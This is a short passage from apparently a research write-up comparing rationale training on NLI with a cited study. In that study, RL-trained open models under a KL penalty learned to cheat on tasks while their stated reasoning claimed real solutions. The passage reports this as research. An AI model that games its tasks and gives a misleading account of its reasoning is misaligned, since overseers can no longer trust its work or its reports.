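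*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* offers a closer comparison, from experiments on open models trained by trial and error. Some runs included a KL penalty, which keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before this training. In those runs, the model learned to cheat on its tasks while its reasoning described actually solving them. Like the loss for written rationales, a KL penalty pulls the text towards a given pattern without specifically punishing mentions of shortcuts. However, the experiments still rewarded cheating, whereas training on correct NLI labels rewards a shortcut only to the extent that it predicts those labels.
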